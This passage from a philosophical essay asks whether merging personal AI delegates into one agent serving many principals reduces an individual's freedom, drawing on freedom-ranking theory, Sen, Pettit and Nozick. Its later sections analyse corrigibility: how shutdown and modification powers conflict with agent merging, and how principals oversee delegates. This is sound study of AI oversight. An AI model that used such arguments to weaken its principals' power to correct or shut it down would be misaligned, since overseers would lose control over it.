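In a harder example from Klemisch-Ahlert, the options are whole ways of life. One includes good food and basic liberties, while the other means starvation and severe restrictions. If each is the only one available, it seems wrong to call them equal in freedom. But part of the difference comes from how we listed the options. A life with freedom of movement contains thousands of further choices, which we miss if we count it as one option. The same applies to the merged agent that delivers paradise. Ana has many options there if she can decide how to spend her days, and it may not really be a paradise if she can't.

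Most survey participants agreed with the first axiom. When each man had one hospital and neither hospital was better on both ratings, 65% judged their freedom equal. This fell to 57% and 55% in two comparisons where one hospital was better on both, and about 40% then thought that the man with the better hospital had more freedom. More participants agreed with strict monotonicity, with 79% saying that a plan with two hospitals offered more freedom than a plan with only one of them. Agreement was lower when the added hospital was terrible. When a third hospital was rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, 55% thought it increased freedom, 30% thought it made no difference and 15% thought it reduced freedom.

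Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tests how much each axiom contributes to the theorem by weakening them in turn. If the only requirement on adding a second option is that it never reduces freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. Foster then also weakens independence, so that adding the same option to two unequal sets can make them tie but can't reverse their order. This allows rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of two, Ana has more freedom with two homes than with one, but no more with twenty than with two.

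All these rankings still ignore how good the options are. Foster concludes that the result depends mostly on the first axiom, and that we are left with counting when all we know about the options is how many there are. If we know what Ana prefers, anyone who wants to keep the axiom has to explain why we should disregard her preferences.

### Premise 1 without counting

Premise 1, that deciding for oneself is worth something beyond its results, doesn't depend on whether paradise and misery tie. An outcome-equivalent merger requires comparing {a, b, c} with {a}, and we can rank those two without the first axiom. By strict monotonicity, {a, c} ranks above {a}. By independence, {a, b, c} then ranks above {a, b}, which ranks above {a}, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a}. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that without the first axiom, we can give each option a positive weight and add the weights up. If the sea counts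 for 5, the city for 4 and the farm for 1, then {a, b, c} scores 10 and {a} scores 5. A home in misery could have a weight close to zero, so it no longer ties with paradise, but Ana still has more freedom with three homes than with one.

Dropping the independence axiom does little harm either, as long as the homes differ. The sea, the city and the farm belong to different groups, and together they offer a wider range than any one of them. Even if a count stops at two, it ranks {a, b, c} above {a}. The measures disagree about many other comparisons, including whether twenty homes offer more freedom than two, but Ana can refuse a merger without settling those.

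Sen's example of hopping home poses a more serious threat. If the city and the farm are to Ana as hopping is to someone who can walk, losing them may not reduce her freedom. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option essential if a person would have less freedom without it. If every option is always essential, their ranking reduces to counting. If each set has exactly one essential option, and an option that is essential in a larger set stays essential in a smaller one, the ranking has the same form as the indirect utility rule, which values a set by its best option. Most people's views probably lie between these extremes. Ana has less freedom with {a} than with {a, b, c} if the city or the farm is essential, and she needs to explain why it is. The city has a better claim than the farm, since she values the city at 7, the farm at 2 and the sea at 10.

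Premise 1 also requires this freedom to be worth something, which the theorem can't show. Someone who believes that choice has only instrumental value can accept all three axioms and agree that Ana has lost freedom, but still hold that she is no worse off.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this separately by asking which man had the better insurance plan, all things considered. They counted participants as valuing freedom for its own sake if those participants preferred the plan they thought offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. More than 80% of participants did this at least once, and they did it in 48% of the cases where it was possible. Some preferred a plan with more hospitals even when its best hospital was worse. When one plan had three hospitals and the other had a single hospital that was slightly better than all of them, 29% preferred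 the plan with three, compared with 16% when the single hospital was much better.

The results supported premise 1 less when the best hospital was obvious and both plans included it. In one comparison, both plans covered an ordinary hospital and one rated 95% for both staff and comfort, and one plan added a third rated 71% for staff and 89% for comfort. Neither man had a reason to pick the third hospital over the best one. Of the participants, 68% thought the longer list gave its owner more freedom, but only 25% thought it made his plan better, and 64% rated the plans equally good. Many participants apparently thought that an option could make someone freer without making him better off. However, the man with the shorter list still had two hospitals, whereas a merger could leave Ana with one home. The participants also judged strangers' plans without having to give anything up, so their answers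 are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice to keep their own options.

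## Measures of freedom that take preferences into account

Counting options leaves out how much Ana likes them. The indirect utility rule instead values a set only by its best option, so under this rule an outcome-equivalent merger involves no loss.

Barberà and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist David Kreps about rankings in which, if set A is at least as good as set B, adding all of B to A makes no difference. Kreps proved that these are exactly the rankings that the indirect utility rule produces from some order of preference over single options. Ana would rather have {a} than {b, c}, so by this property the city and the farm add nothing once she has the sea. Anyone who thinks she does lose something without them has to reject this property and hold that options she would gladly trade for the sea can still be worth having alongside it.

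The rule also assumes that whoever picks from the set picks well. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy picked, a person would judge a set by its worst option, which for Ana is the farm. If an agent always picks what Ana would have picked, then under the rule she gains nothing by picking for herself.

### Tastes that may change

An option that Ana wouldn't pick today may still be useful as insurance. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and an option from it later, as someone does by booking a restaurant in the morning and ordering from its menu in the evening. Such a person may prefer {a, b} both to {a} and to {b}, which can't happen under the indirect utility rule. Kreps proved that people with this preference for flexibility rank sets as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. If pₛ is the probability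 that a person will have tastes s, and uₛ(x) is what option x is worth to them with those tastes, then:

V(S) = the sum, over all s, of pₛ × (the largest uₛ(x) for any x in S).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ana comes to value the city at 10 and the sea at 7, while the farm stays at 2. Then:

V({a}) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4

V({a, b, c}) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10

Keeping the city available is worth 0.6 to her, even though she will probably never move there. Keeping the farm is worth nothing, because V({a, b}) is also 10.

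A merger that left Ana by the sea for good would therefore make her 0.6 worse off, but a merged agent that notices the change and moves her would also give her 10. Flexibility gives her no reason to refuse an agent that is perfectly informed about her.

It does give her a reason to refuse a badly informed merged agent. Suppose the agent notices a real change in her tastes with probability q and, when her tastes haven't changed, moves her to the city by mistake with probability f. Each mistaken move leaves her 3 worse off, so on average she gets 9.4 + 0.6q − 2.4f. An agent that notices every real change but mistakenly moves her one time in four when her tastes haven't changed gives her 9.4, the same as an agent that never moves her.

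Flexibility can also matter to someone who is certain of her tastes. Barberà and colleagues describe a model by Salvador Barberà and Birgit Grodal in which a person is unsure which options will still be available, as when a restaurant may have run out of a dish on its menu. If there is a 10% chance that the house by the sea will be unavailable, and having no home is worth 0, then {a} is worth 9 and {a, b, c} is worth 9.7. Again, Ana loses nothing if the merged agent would then find her the home in the city.

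Kreps's theorem concerns how people rank sets of options and leaves open why. It requires only that a larger set never rank below a smaller one inside it, and that if adding B to A makes no difference, adding B still makes no difference after A has gained further options. Ranking sets by the number of options they contain meets both conditions, so we can describe someone who ranks them this way as uncertain about their tastes, even if they are certain.

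Foster uses a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's model in which every possible order of preference is equally likely, and an option is worth the number of options that are no better than it, including itself. With three homes, the best is worth 3, the middle one 2 and the worst 1. If a set is worth as much as its best home, then on average a set with one home is worth 2, a set with two homes 2⅔ and the full set 3, which is the same order we get by counting.

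This makes it harder to test whether Ana values choosing for its own sake. If she pays to keep the city and the farm available, she may enjoy having the choice, or she may be insuring against a change of taste. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, improved on Kreps's model by having people rank a richer collection of sets, so that a ranking identifies a unique set of possible future tastes. Their model also allows for people who would sometimes rather commit themselves than keep their options open. But even if we know which uncertainty would explain Ana's ranking, she may have had another reason for it. A better test would be to offer her a merged agent that she trusts to follow her tastes, and see whether she still pays to keep her own delegate.

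In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, Suppes doubts that a single utility function could capture all the effects of later freedom. He thinks it is often reasonable to aim for more freedom of choice later instead of maximizing expected utility now. This seems sensible for someone who can't list the tastes they might acquire, let alone assign them probabilities. However, if Ana keeps her options open only because she can't predict what she will want, she could just as well rely on an agent that responds correctly to her wants as they arise.

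### Preferences a reasonable person might have

We can also give weight to unchosen options when we are certain of Ana's preferences. In 1982 the economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed asking what reasonable people might prefer in her position. As Barberà and colleagues explain, an option is significant in a set if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. The sea, the city and the farm are all significant if each would be some reasonable person's first choice, even though Ana herself would never choose the farm.

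Jones and Sugden considered two principles that sound plausible. Adding a significant option to a set increases freedom, and adding an insignificant option leaves freedom unchanged. These principles conflict with the axiom that all one-option sets offer equal freedom. Sen's example of walking or hopping home shows the conflict if every reasonable person would rather walk. Walking is significant, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. The axiom implies that {hop} and {walk} offer the same freedom. Hopping is insignificant, so {walk} offers the same freedom as {walk, hop}. It follows that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself.

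Sugden argued that people who value choice as an exercise of judgement should doubt that adding a significant option always increases freedom. Someone choosing between three homes with different strengths has to weigh them against each other. If a fourth home becomes available that is obviously better than the rest, the person no longer needs to weigh them and may have less scope for real choice. On this view, Ana would lose most in a merger when the decision is close, and very little when any sensible person would choose the sea.

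*On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) uses reasonable preferences to measure freedom. It counts only the options that at least one reasonable person would rank best in the set. Ana's full set scores 3, or 2 if no reasonable person would choose the farm, and {a} scores 1. Hopping no longer counts, but two miserable homes still beat one in paradise if reasonable people disagree about which of the miserable homes is worse. The paper also studies a variant that deals with this problem by first removing any option that every reasonable person would think worse than something in the other set. The miserable homes then score 0 and paradise scores 1, while Ana's two sets still score 3 and 1.

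Someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Jones and Sugden took that decision as given. Barberà and colleagues mention the alternative of using the preferences that people in the society actually have. Ana's freedom would then depend on other people's tastes, and she could become less free because farming had gone out of fashion. Sen's writing on freedom of choice seems to avoid this by using the person's own preferences. But if Ana has one settled order of preference, it is hard to see why her preferences would give any weight to the farm.

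Barberà and colleagues list several reasons for valuing freedom that could help explain why it should matter to Ana that other people would choose a farm. Two come from John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that individual choice keeps a society diverse, but if everyone's merger is outcome-equivalent, people will live in the same variety of homes as before. He also thought that people develop their faculties by choosing. A merger could threaten this benefit even if Ana's home stays the same, though choosing between the sea and the city would probably exercise her judgement more than choosing between a good apple and a rotten one.

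Barberà and colleagues class both of Mill's reasons as instrumental, because in each of them freedom is a means to something else, either diversity or better judgement. The only reason on their list that they class as intrinsic comes from Robert Nozick, who thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan. An agent could perhaps train Ana's judgement in another way, such as giving her practice decisions, but if it shaped her life on her behalf, she would not have shaped it herself. Nozick's argument applies better to her choice of home than to most of the small purchases that people now leave to agents.

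### Essential options and plural preferences

Clemens Puppe uses Ana's ranking of whole sets of options to identify which options are essential to her, so he does not have to decide what is reasonable. An option is essential if she would have less freedom without it. Puppe requires every set to contain at least one essential option, and treats a set as equal to the set of its essential options.

This is convenient, but it doesn't settle whether Ana should regard the city as essential. A later result by Klaus Nehring and Puppe, reported by Barberà and colleagues, shows more of what she commits herself to if she does. It assumes that adding options never reduces freedom, and that an option which adds freedom to a set also adds freedom to any smaller set inside it. Her ranking then matches a list of preference orders, in the sense that adding B to A makes no difference exactly when, by every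 order on the list, A already contains something at least as good as each option in B. So if adding the city to {a} increases Ana's freedom, at least one order on the list must put the city above the sea, and we can ask whose preference that is. It might be one that Ana could acquire, which takes us back to flexibility, or one that some other reasonable person holds.

Foster begins with such a list of preferences. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, by every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other's. If the preferences disagree, Foster leaves the two sets unranked. We can still compare them by counting the options each set covers. A set covers an option if, by every preference on the list, it contains something at least as good.

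If the list has only Ana's own order (sea, city, farm), {a} covers all three homes and scores 3. If we add the order (city, sea, farm), {a} covers the sea and the farm but not the city, so it scores 2. If we also add (farm, sea, city), {a} covers only itself and scores 1. The full set scores 3 in every case. The measure is therefore the indirect utility rule when the list has one preference, and it becomes a count of options as the list grows to include every possible order.

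Whether Ana has lost nothing or two thirds of her options then depends entirely on which preferences we list. Foster's reason for a long list is that people may not know which preference they will have when they choose. This argument values flexibility without assigning probabilities to the preferences, and Foster accepts that unchosen options lose their value if the preference is settled beforehand. So a merged agent that responds to Ana's eventual preference would leave her no worse off. Ana could reply that the list should include the preferences of people she might reasonably have become, even if she never will, but then she is relying on something like Nozick's argument rather than Foster's.

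### Better homes and fewer options

The most direct way to combine quality and freedom is to measure them separately and then decide which matters more. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu did this in *Ranking opportunity sets* (1994), which presents four rules for a person whose order of preference is known. Suppose a merged agent can get Ana a larger house by the sea (h), worth 11 to her, that her own delegate couldn't have obtained. She would then have {h} instead of {a, b, c}.

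- **Quality first.** The set with the better best option wins, and the number of options only breaks ties. Ana should accept h, and she should accept it even if it were worth 10.01 and she had a thousand homes to choose from.
- **Number first.** The set with more options wins, and quality only breaks ties. Ana should refuse h, even if it were worth 1,000. By this rule {b, c} also beats {h}, although she likes h better than either the city or the farm.
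- **Leximax.** We compare the best options, then the second-best if the best are the same, and so on. If one set runs out first, the other wins. Ana should accept h because it beats the sea in the first comparison.
- **Dominance.** One set ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both quality and number, and better on one of them. The merger improves quality and reduces number, so the rule gives no answer.

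An outcome-equivalent merger that leaves Ana with {a} instead of {a, b, c} reduces her freedom under all four rules. Her best option, a, is in both sets, so the comparison depends on the extra options, b and c.

Few people would accept either kind of strict priority. Always putting quality first would mean giving up every choice for the slightest improvement, and always putting number first would mean accepting terrible homes in order to have two of them. The economists Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen characterised rules that allow a trade-off between the two. A set gets λ₁ points for each option, inside or outside the set, that is no better than the set's best option, and λ₂ points for each option it contains. With four homes in total, {h} scores 4λ₁ + λ₂ and {a, b, c} scores 3λ₁ + 3λ₂. Ana should accept h if λ₁ is more than twice λ₂.

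However, this score depends only on the ranking of the homes, so a slightly larger house and a palace count the same. Ana would more naturally compare how much each home is worth to her. If choosing is worth 2 to her, as supposed earlier, she should refuse a house worth 11 but accept one worth 13.

Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, object to all four of Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's rules with an example from Amartya Sen. Someone with twelve equally good options is given a thirteenth, to be beheaded at dawn. Under each rule, the person is now better off. Potoms and Lauwers quote Pattanaik and Xu's own remark that even libertarians who value freedom intrinsically wouldn't normally count this as an increase in freedom.

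Potoms and Lauwers instead compare the best options and, if these are equally good, count how many options tie for best. Beheading then adds nothing, while removing one of the twelve good options is a loss. Ana has a single favourite, so she loses nothing in an outcome-equivalent merger. If the city were also worth 10, she would lose something. Her preferences couldn't then settle where she lives, so there would be more left for her to decide, even though she would have little at stake in which home she got.

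The rules so far also assume that Ana knows her options well. *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices* (Arlegi and Dimitrov, 2005) allows for options that a person knows too little about to evaluate, like an unfamiliar brand in a supermarket. One of its rules subtracts the number of unknown options from the number of known ones. If Ana has never been near a farm and so can't evaluate one of her three options, {a, b, c} scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as {a}, and the merger leaves her score unchanged. She loses freedom by merging if the rule instead puts having more known options first, and gains if it puts having fewer unknown options first. Many of the options on a long list may also be nearly the same. *Lexicographic criteria for ranking opportunity sets with similarities* (Vázquez, 2022) uses similarity to shorten the list, then ranks what is left.

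### Intrinsic and instrumental value

We can test what kind of value a rule expresses by supposing that Ana's tastes will never change, that the merged agent knows them, and that it always gets her what she prefers. If she then loses nothing under the rule, the unchosen options mattered only for their effect on results. This is true of the indirect utility rule and of preference for flexibility, although someone who values flexibility may seem to value choice itself. The same is true of Foster's plural preferences when they represent tastes that Ana might acquire.

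Ana still loses something under Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's rules, which give weight to the number of options even when her preferences are known. These rules express an intrinsic value but don't justify it. Foster objects that such combinations look ad hoc without an explanation of why options a person will never choose are valuable to them. Rules based on reasonable preferences come closer to explaining this. Whether the value they express is intrinsic depends on whether we follow Nozick or Mill.

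The discussion so far assumes that the merger reduces Ana's options from {a, b, c} to {a}, which a supporter of merging could dispute. If the merged agent would have given her the city had she preferred it, perhaps the city is still one of her options and the only change is that the agent chooses for her. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, whose job is chosen by an anonymous official, and thinks this may well matter even if she would have chosen the same job herself. But Foster treats this as an objection to the process of choice, which a ranking of option sets doesn't measure.

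The table assumes that the merger reduces Ana's options to one. "Loss" means she does worse than with {a, b, c}, and "gain" means she does better.

| Rule | Same home, {a} | Better home, {h} | Value of unchosen options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | No loss | Gain | None |
| Preference for flexibility | Loss of 0.6, or none if the agent follows her tastes | Gain if the agent follows her tastes | Instrumental |
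| Plural preferences | Loss if a listed preference puts the city or the farm above the sea | Unranked if a listed preference puts the city or the farm above h | Instrumental if Ana might acquire these preferences |
| Number of options a reasonable person might choose | Loss | Loss | Intrinsic for Nozick, instrumental for Mill |
| Essential options | Loss if the city or the farm is essential | Depends on how Ana ranks the sets | Depends on why they are essential |
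| Quality first | Loss | Gain | Intrinsic, but only breaks ties |
| Number first | Loss | Loss | Intrinsic, and outweighs any gain in quality |
| Leximax | Loss | Gain | Intrinsic, but only breaks ties |
| Dominance | Loss | Unranked | Intrinsic |
| Weighted quality and number | Loss | Gain if λ₁ is more than twice λ₂ | Intrinsic |
| Number of options tied for best | No loss | Gain | Intrinsic, but only for options tied for best |
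| Known minus unknown options | Loss if she knows all three homes, none if she doesn't know the farm | Same as for {a}, if she knows h | Intrinsic for known options, negative for unknown ones |

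## The difference between controlling a result and getting the result one wants

Suppose a merged agent would have put Ana in the city had she preferred it. Whether the city is still open to her after the merger depends on what it takes to control a result. Ana controls where she lives if she names a home and gets it, but not if an official draws her address from a hat and it happens to be by the sea, where she wants to live. Having a merged agent choose her home falls somewhere between these cases, and so does having her own delegate choose it.

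### The accident victim

Sen distinguished control from effective freedom. People have control if they make a decision themselves, and effective freedom if things turn out as they would have chosen, whoever makes the decision. In his example, from the 1983 article *Liberty and Social Choice*, an accident leaves someone unconscious, and a companion who knows the victim well chooses the treatment the victim would have chosen. In Pettit's version, the doctors respect the patient's wishes although they think this makes recovery less likely. Sen thought that choosing as the patient would have chosen served the patient's liberty, and that looking only at who exercises control was therefore "inadequate".

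The doctors' doubts matter to the example because, if the patient's preferred treatment were also medically best, we couldn't tell whether the doctors were serving the patient's liberty or just the patient's health.

However, the patient can't decide anything. Suppose the patient wakes up and the companion keeps answering the doctors' questions, correctly every time. Most patients would want the doctors to ask them instead. So the example shows that following people's preferences respects their liberty when they can't decide for themselves. Ana can decide for herself, and the example doesn't show that following her preferences is just as good as letting her decide.

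Sen also had a practical reason to care about effective freedom. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) quotes his remark that it is often very hard to give each person all the levers of control over their own life. People also don't always want that control. Very few airline passengers, for example, want to land the plane themselves, even though they want to land safely.

### The result machine

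Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an experience machine that would give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, perhaps because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Nozick then imagined a result machine, which would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced. The results would be real, but Nozick was still disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives for us.

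An outcome-equivalent merger resembles a result machine. If we share Nozick's reaction, effective freedom can't be all we want, because the machine's users have as much of it as anyone could. But the reaction depends on what kind of result the machine produces. Few people would mind if it filed their tax return exactly as they would have done, but many would mind if it wrote their wedding speech, since much of the point of the speech is that they wrote it. Finding a home is more like the tax return for someone who hates viewing houses, and more like the speech for someone who sees the search as part of planning their life.

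Nozick's example also applies to Ana's own delegate, which searches, negotiates and signs on her behalf. If she objects to the merged agent because it lives her life for her, she should object to the delegate too. To object only to the merger, she needs to appeal to a kind of control that she can have without doing the work herself.

### Preferences that settle the result

Pettit's account of decisive preference describes this kind of control. Ana's preference can settle where she lives even if she does nothing, but she has to get what she prefers because she prefers it. Always getting it isn't sufficient, so the case of the official with the hat doesn't count. Begon reads Sen's effective freedom as including lucky matches like this, and denies that they are freedom. Cohen also accused Sen of counting them as freedom, and Pettit doesn't try to defend him against the charge.

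One of Pettit's two further conditions is that a person's preference must decide the result whatever she prefers. If Ana would get the sea whether she preferred the sea or the city, her preference does not decide the result. Pettit argues that without this condition, prisoners could become free by learning to like prison.

The other condition is about favour, and the oil-rich ruler's subjects fail to meet it. Pettit defends it in the same way. Without this condition, a servant who gets what he wants only as long as his master likes him could free himself by learning to enjoy flattering him. This connects Pettit's reading of Sen with the republican tradition, which understands freedom as non-domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does.

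Sen seems not to have accepted the condition about favour. Begon describes Sen's example of a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants, either because volunteers always help her out of goodwill or because she has servants who must obey her. Sen doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and says that she is able to go out in both. Begon thinks the woman with volunteers lacks something, because their goodwill may run out and she may have to court it. Begon adds that we can replace the servants with machines if servants make us uneasy. The machines are then rather like a delegate, and the volunteers are like a merged agent that reliably helps Ana but doesn't take orders from her.

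People's intuitions differ here partly because they want different things from freedom. Cohen identified two values in successfully exercising freedom: the world conforms to my will, and I make it conform. He thought the second sometimes mattered little. Begon replies that it matters a great deal in politics, because a government that overrides people's choices for their own good treats them as bad judges of their own interests. This reply gives more support to Ana's objection to an agent that runs a town's affairs than to an objection to one that orders groceries for two flatmates.

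Olsaretti (2005) defends Sen without asking for so much control. As Begon sets out the argument, what people do improves their lives only if they endorse it, and they are most likely to endorse it if they chose it freely and could have declined. Endorsing something only means that nobody forced it on them. Ana would then lose little if she is glad to live by the sea and nobody made her live there. Begon objects that brainwashed people could also count as endorsing their lives, and that if brainwashing worked better than choice, we would have no reason to let people choose. Begon therefore also requires that people decide under good conditions, including knowing the relevant facts and being free from coercion.

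### Freedom, power and interference

Even if Ana's preferences help to settle where she lives, other people's preferences may help to settle it too. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, provide terms for this:

- **Freedom** is the dependence of a person's own result on that person's preferences.
- **Power** is the dependence of another person's result on one's own preferences.
- **Interference** is the dependence of one's own result on another person's preferences.

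These definitions concern what would have happened if someone had wanted something else, not who performs the action. A voter who marks a ballot with only one candidate has acted, but has no freedom in this sense because the result would have been the same whatever the voter wanted.

Neri and Rommeswinkel illustrate the terms with an organisation of two people and two decisions that each affect them both. In a hierarchy, the boss makes both decisions and so has freedom and power without interference, while the subordinate has only interference. If each person makes one decision, both have some freedom, power and interference. Their laboratory experiment suggests that people value decision rights mostly because they dislike interference.

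A storm that wrecks the house by the sea doesn't interfere with Ana in this sense, because nobody's preferences caused it. Sen's view might explain why losing the house to Ben's wishes would be different. He thought it "especially obnoxious" for one person to deliberately violate another's freedom, even when the victim's overall freedom is much the same. But Ben may not be violating Ana's freedom, since he may only have a wish about where she lives, which the merged agent takes into account.

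### Ben's wishes about Ana's home

Suppose Ben would like Ana to live near him in the city and doesn't care whether she otherwise lives by the sea or on a farm. Ana still values the sea at 10, the city at 7 and the farm at 2. The merged agent adds their utilities with equal weights.

If having Ana in the city is worth 2 to Ben, the total is 10 + 0 = 10 for the sea and 7 + 2 = 9 for the city, so Ana gets the sea. If it is worth 4 to him, the totals are 10 and 7 + 4 = 11, and she gets the city. Ana's own preferences are the same in both cases. Even when she gets the sea, as she wants, she gets it only because Ben doesn't care enough about having her in the city to change the result.

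Ana keeps some freedom because her preferences still affect the totals, but a weak preference may not be enough to decide the result. Suppose the city is worth 2 to Ben and 9 to Ana, who still slightly prefers the sea. The totals are now 10 for the sea and 11 for the city, so she has to move. Her preference for the sea is decisive only if it is strong enough, so it fails Pettit's condition that a preference must be decisive whatever its content.

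With separate delegates, Ben would need Ana's agreement. Moving to the city would leave her 3 units worse off (10 − 7 = 3), so her delegate would refuse any payment worth less than 3 units to her.

| Value to Ben of Ana living in the city | Merged agent | Separate delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sea (10 against 7) | Sea |
| 2 | Sea (10 against 9) | Sea, because Ben would pay at most 2 |
| 4 | City (11 against 10), with no payment | City if Ben pays her between 3 and 4, otherwise sea |

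If the move is worth 4 to Ben and he pays Ana 3.5, she ends up in the city with 7 + 3.5 = 10.5, and Ben gains 0.5. She lives in the same place as she would after the merger, which Coase's argument about easy bargaining predicts. But the merger leaves her with 7 and Ben with 4. An agent that only maximises the total has no reason to compensate her, because a payment from Ben to Ana leaves the total unchanged.

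Separate delegates don't protect Ana from all interference. Ben's preferences affect where she lives even when he has to pay, because she moves if he wants it enough and stays if he doesn't. He can also outbid her for a house that neither of them owns yet. But with separate delegates, his wish for her to move can give her a new option, the city plus some money, which she is free to turn down, whereas with the merged agent it can remove her option of living by the sea.

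The difference grows with the number of principals. If 1,000 people each value Ana living in the city at 0.01, perhaps because the coast road is busy, their wishes add 10 to the city's total. The total becomes 17, and Ana has to move even though she is the only one who cares much. If the 1,000 people had separate delegates, they could still pool their money and offer her 3 or more to move, but she could refuse.

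Ana also gains power, because her wishes about Ben's home and the homes of the 1,000 others now count toward the same total. Someone who likes influence could regard this as fair compensation, but someone who just wants to decide about their own life may have no use for a small say in everyone else's. The merged agent could perhaps ignore people's wishes about one another's homes, so that each principal keeps control of certain decisions, but simply adding up utilities doesn't do this.

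Ana may also want Ben's wishes to count. If he is ill and needs a friend nearby, she might be happy to move whenever her company matters more to him than the sea matters to her. Pettit allows for preferences that include a willingness to defer to other people in some situations. If Ana would defer in exactly the cases where the merged agent moves her, her preference is still decisive. But it is very unlikely that thousands of principals would all want to defer to one another at exactly the rate that equal weights require.

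### Two kinds of equivalence

A merged agent can also get Ana the same result as her own delegate by luck, depending on how Ben happens to feel. When her move is worth 2 to Ben, both get her the sea. When it is worth 4, the results differ, because her own delegate would have got her either the sea or a payment.

This gives Ana a reason to worry that has little to do with the value of choosing. Ben may change his mind next year. She might start humouring him so that he doesn't come to want her nearby, or hide how much she likes the city. Pettit treats this sort of ingratiation as a sign that a person depends on someone's favour. Ben can't order her to move, and the merged agent counts his wishes only at their agreed weight, so he isn't her master. But she can lose the house because of his feelings, and he doesn't need her agreement or have to pay her anything.

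We could ask for a stricter equivalence, in which Ana gets what her own delegate would have got her no matter what she and everyone else prefer. The merged agent would then have to work out what the separate delegates would have agreed on and deliver exactly that, including Ben's payment. Ana's results would depend on her preferences and Ben's just as they did before, so by Neri and Rommeswinkel's definitions she would have the same freedom and suffer the same interference. Premise 3 says that a merger takes away some of her deciding even if the result is the same. That claim would then have to be based on Ana's loss of the right to refuse, even though the agent always refuses on her behalf when she would have.

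### Whether Ana had already stopped deciding

The comparison so far assumes that Ana makes the decision if she has her own delegate. A critic could say that she gave up the decision when she took on the delegate. The delegate reads the listings, haggles with the seller and signs the contract, and Ana may only learn her new address afterwards. If she was content to let one machine decide, she can hardly appeal to self-determination when a different machine takes over and gets her the same house. On this view, premise 2 is false, and a merger doesn't take the decision away from her because she had already given it up.

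This objection is serious, and it is correct about some delegates. But people can hand over a task without handing over the authority to decide. Someone who hires a builder doesn't lay the bricks, but still decides whether to have an extension. Whether the objection applies to Ana depends on how much authority she keeps.

If Ana tells her delegate to look only by the sea, that determines where it looks. If she told a merged agent the same thing, it would treat her words as evidence of how much she values the sea, and weigh this against what everyone else values. It might even ignore her. In Dai's version, the AIs check the new agent's goal once, while they are building it. If the goal records Ana's tastes as they were on that day, nothing she says later makes any difference. The agent would follow her later wishes only if its goal referred to whatever she wants at the time.

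Ana can also overrule her delegate, for instance by cancelling the purchase of a farm. This power is of little use unless the delegate tells her what it is about to do and leaves her time to object. The employees in Anthropic's Project Deal had no such chance. After a merger, Ana's objection might change the agent's estimate of what she wants, but it wouldn't by itself stop the purchase.

A principal can dismiss a delegate that keeps getting things wrong and use another. Pettit counts the threat of dismissal as one way a person's preference can control what others do. An AI may not care about being replaced, but the company that sells it probably does, and a replacement may do better anyway. But if her delegate has merged, the principal has already transferred her money and passwords to an agent that also works for other people, and she may have nothing left to hire a new one.

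Her delegate's sole loyalty is a different kind of advantage, because Ana doesn't have to do anything to benefit from it. Ben has to pay her at least 3 because her delegate would turn down an offer of 2, even while she was asleep. A merged agent has no reason to take her side against Ben.

Present-day agents may not offer all of this. A company runs the agent and can change or withdraw it, and other companies can refuse to deal with it, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. A delegate that Ana has only as long as a company allows it falls well short of Pettit's condition about favour. Pettit notes that people depend less on others' favour the harder it is for others to impose their will. Ana depends much less on any one company if she can easily switch between five of them.

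Premise 2 therefore holds for a delegate that follows instructions, reports in time and is easy to replace. It is doubtful for agents like those in Project Deal, but even their principals would lose an agent that works only for them if the agents were merged.

### Why a shutdown power gets in the way of merging

Dai's argument about shutdown suggests that the merged agent couldn't let Ana keep all her powers over it. AI researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

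Each delegate is corrigible to a different person. Suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates merge, and Ana keeps the power to change the merged agent. She could raise her own weight in its formula the next day, and the compromise Ben agreed to would be worthless. The power to shut the agent down would be nearly as bad for Ben, because the agent would hold his money and Ana could threaten to shut it down whenever a decision went against her. Each delegate should therefore refuse to merge if the other person would keep either power.

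The two of them could instead hold the powers jointly, so that changing the agent or shutting it down requires both to agree. That would protect the compromise, but Ana could no longer correct the agent alone. With 1,000 principals and a majority vote, she would have one vote in a thousand.

Dai was mainly worried about competitiveness, but the argument also supports premise 3. The merger is binding on Ben partly because Ana can't undo it, so an engineer couldn't simply redesign it to preserve her authority. The argument is weaker for limited powers, since Ben might not mind if Ana could veto her own change of address, as long as she couldn't change the rest of the formula.

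Dai also said only that there seemed to be a difficulty and did not prove that such a merger is impossible. Perhaps delegates could merge for one type of decision, or for a month at a time, and principals could take back their assets at the end. But whatever makes it easier for Ana to leave also makes it easier for Ben to leave as soon as the agent rules against him, and the merged agent then starts to look like two delegates with a contract.

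### Powers that Ana never uses

Suppose Ana gives her delegate one instruction, likes the house it finds and never speaks to it again. She never overrules it or thinks of dismissing it. Her neighbour Carla has a merged agent and an identical house. Is there still a difference between their situations?

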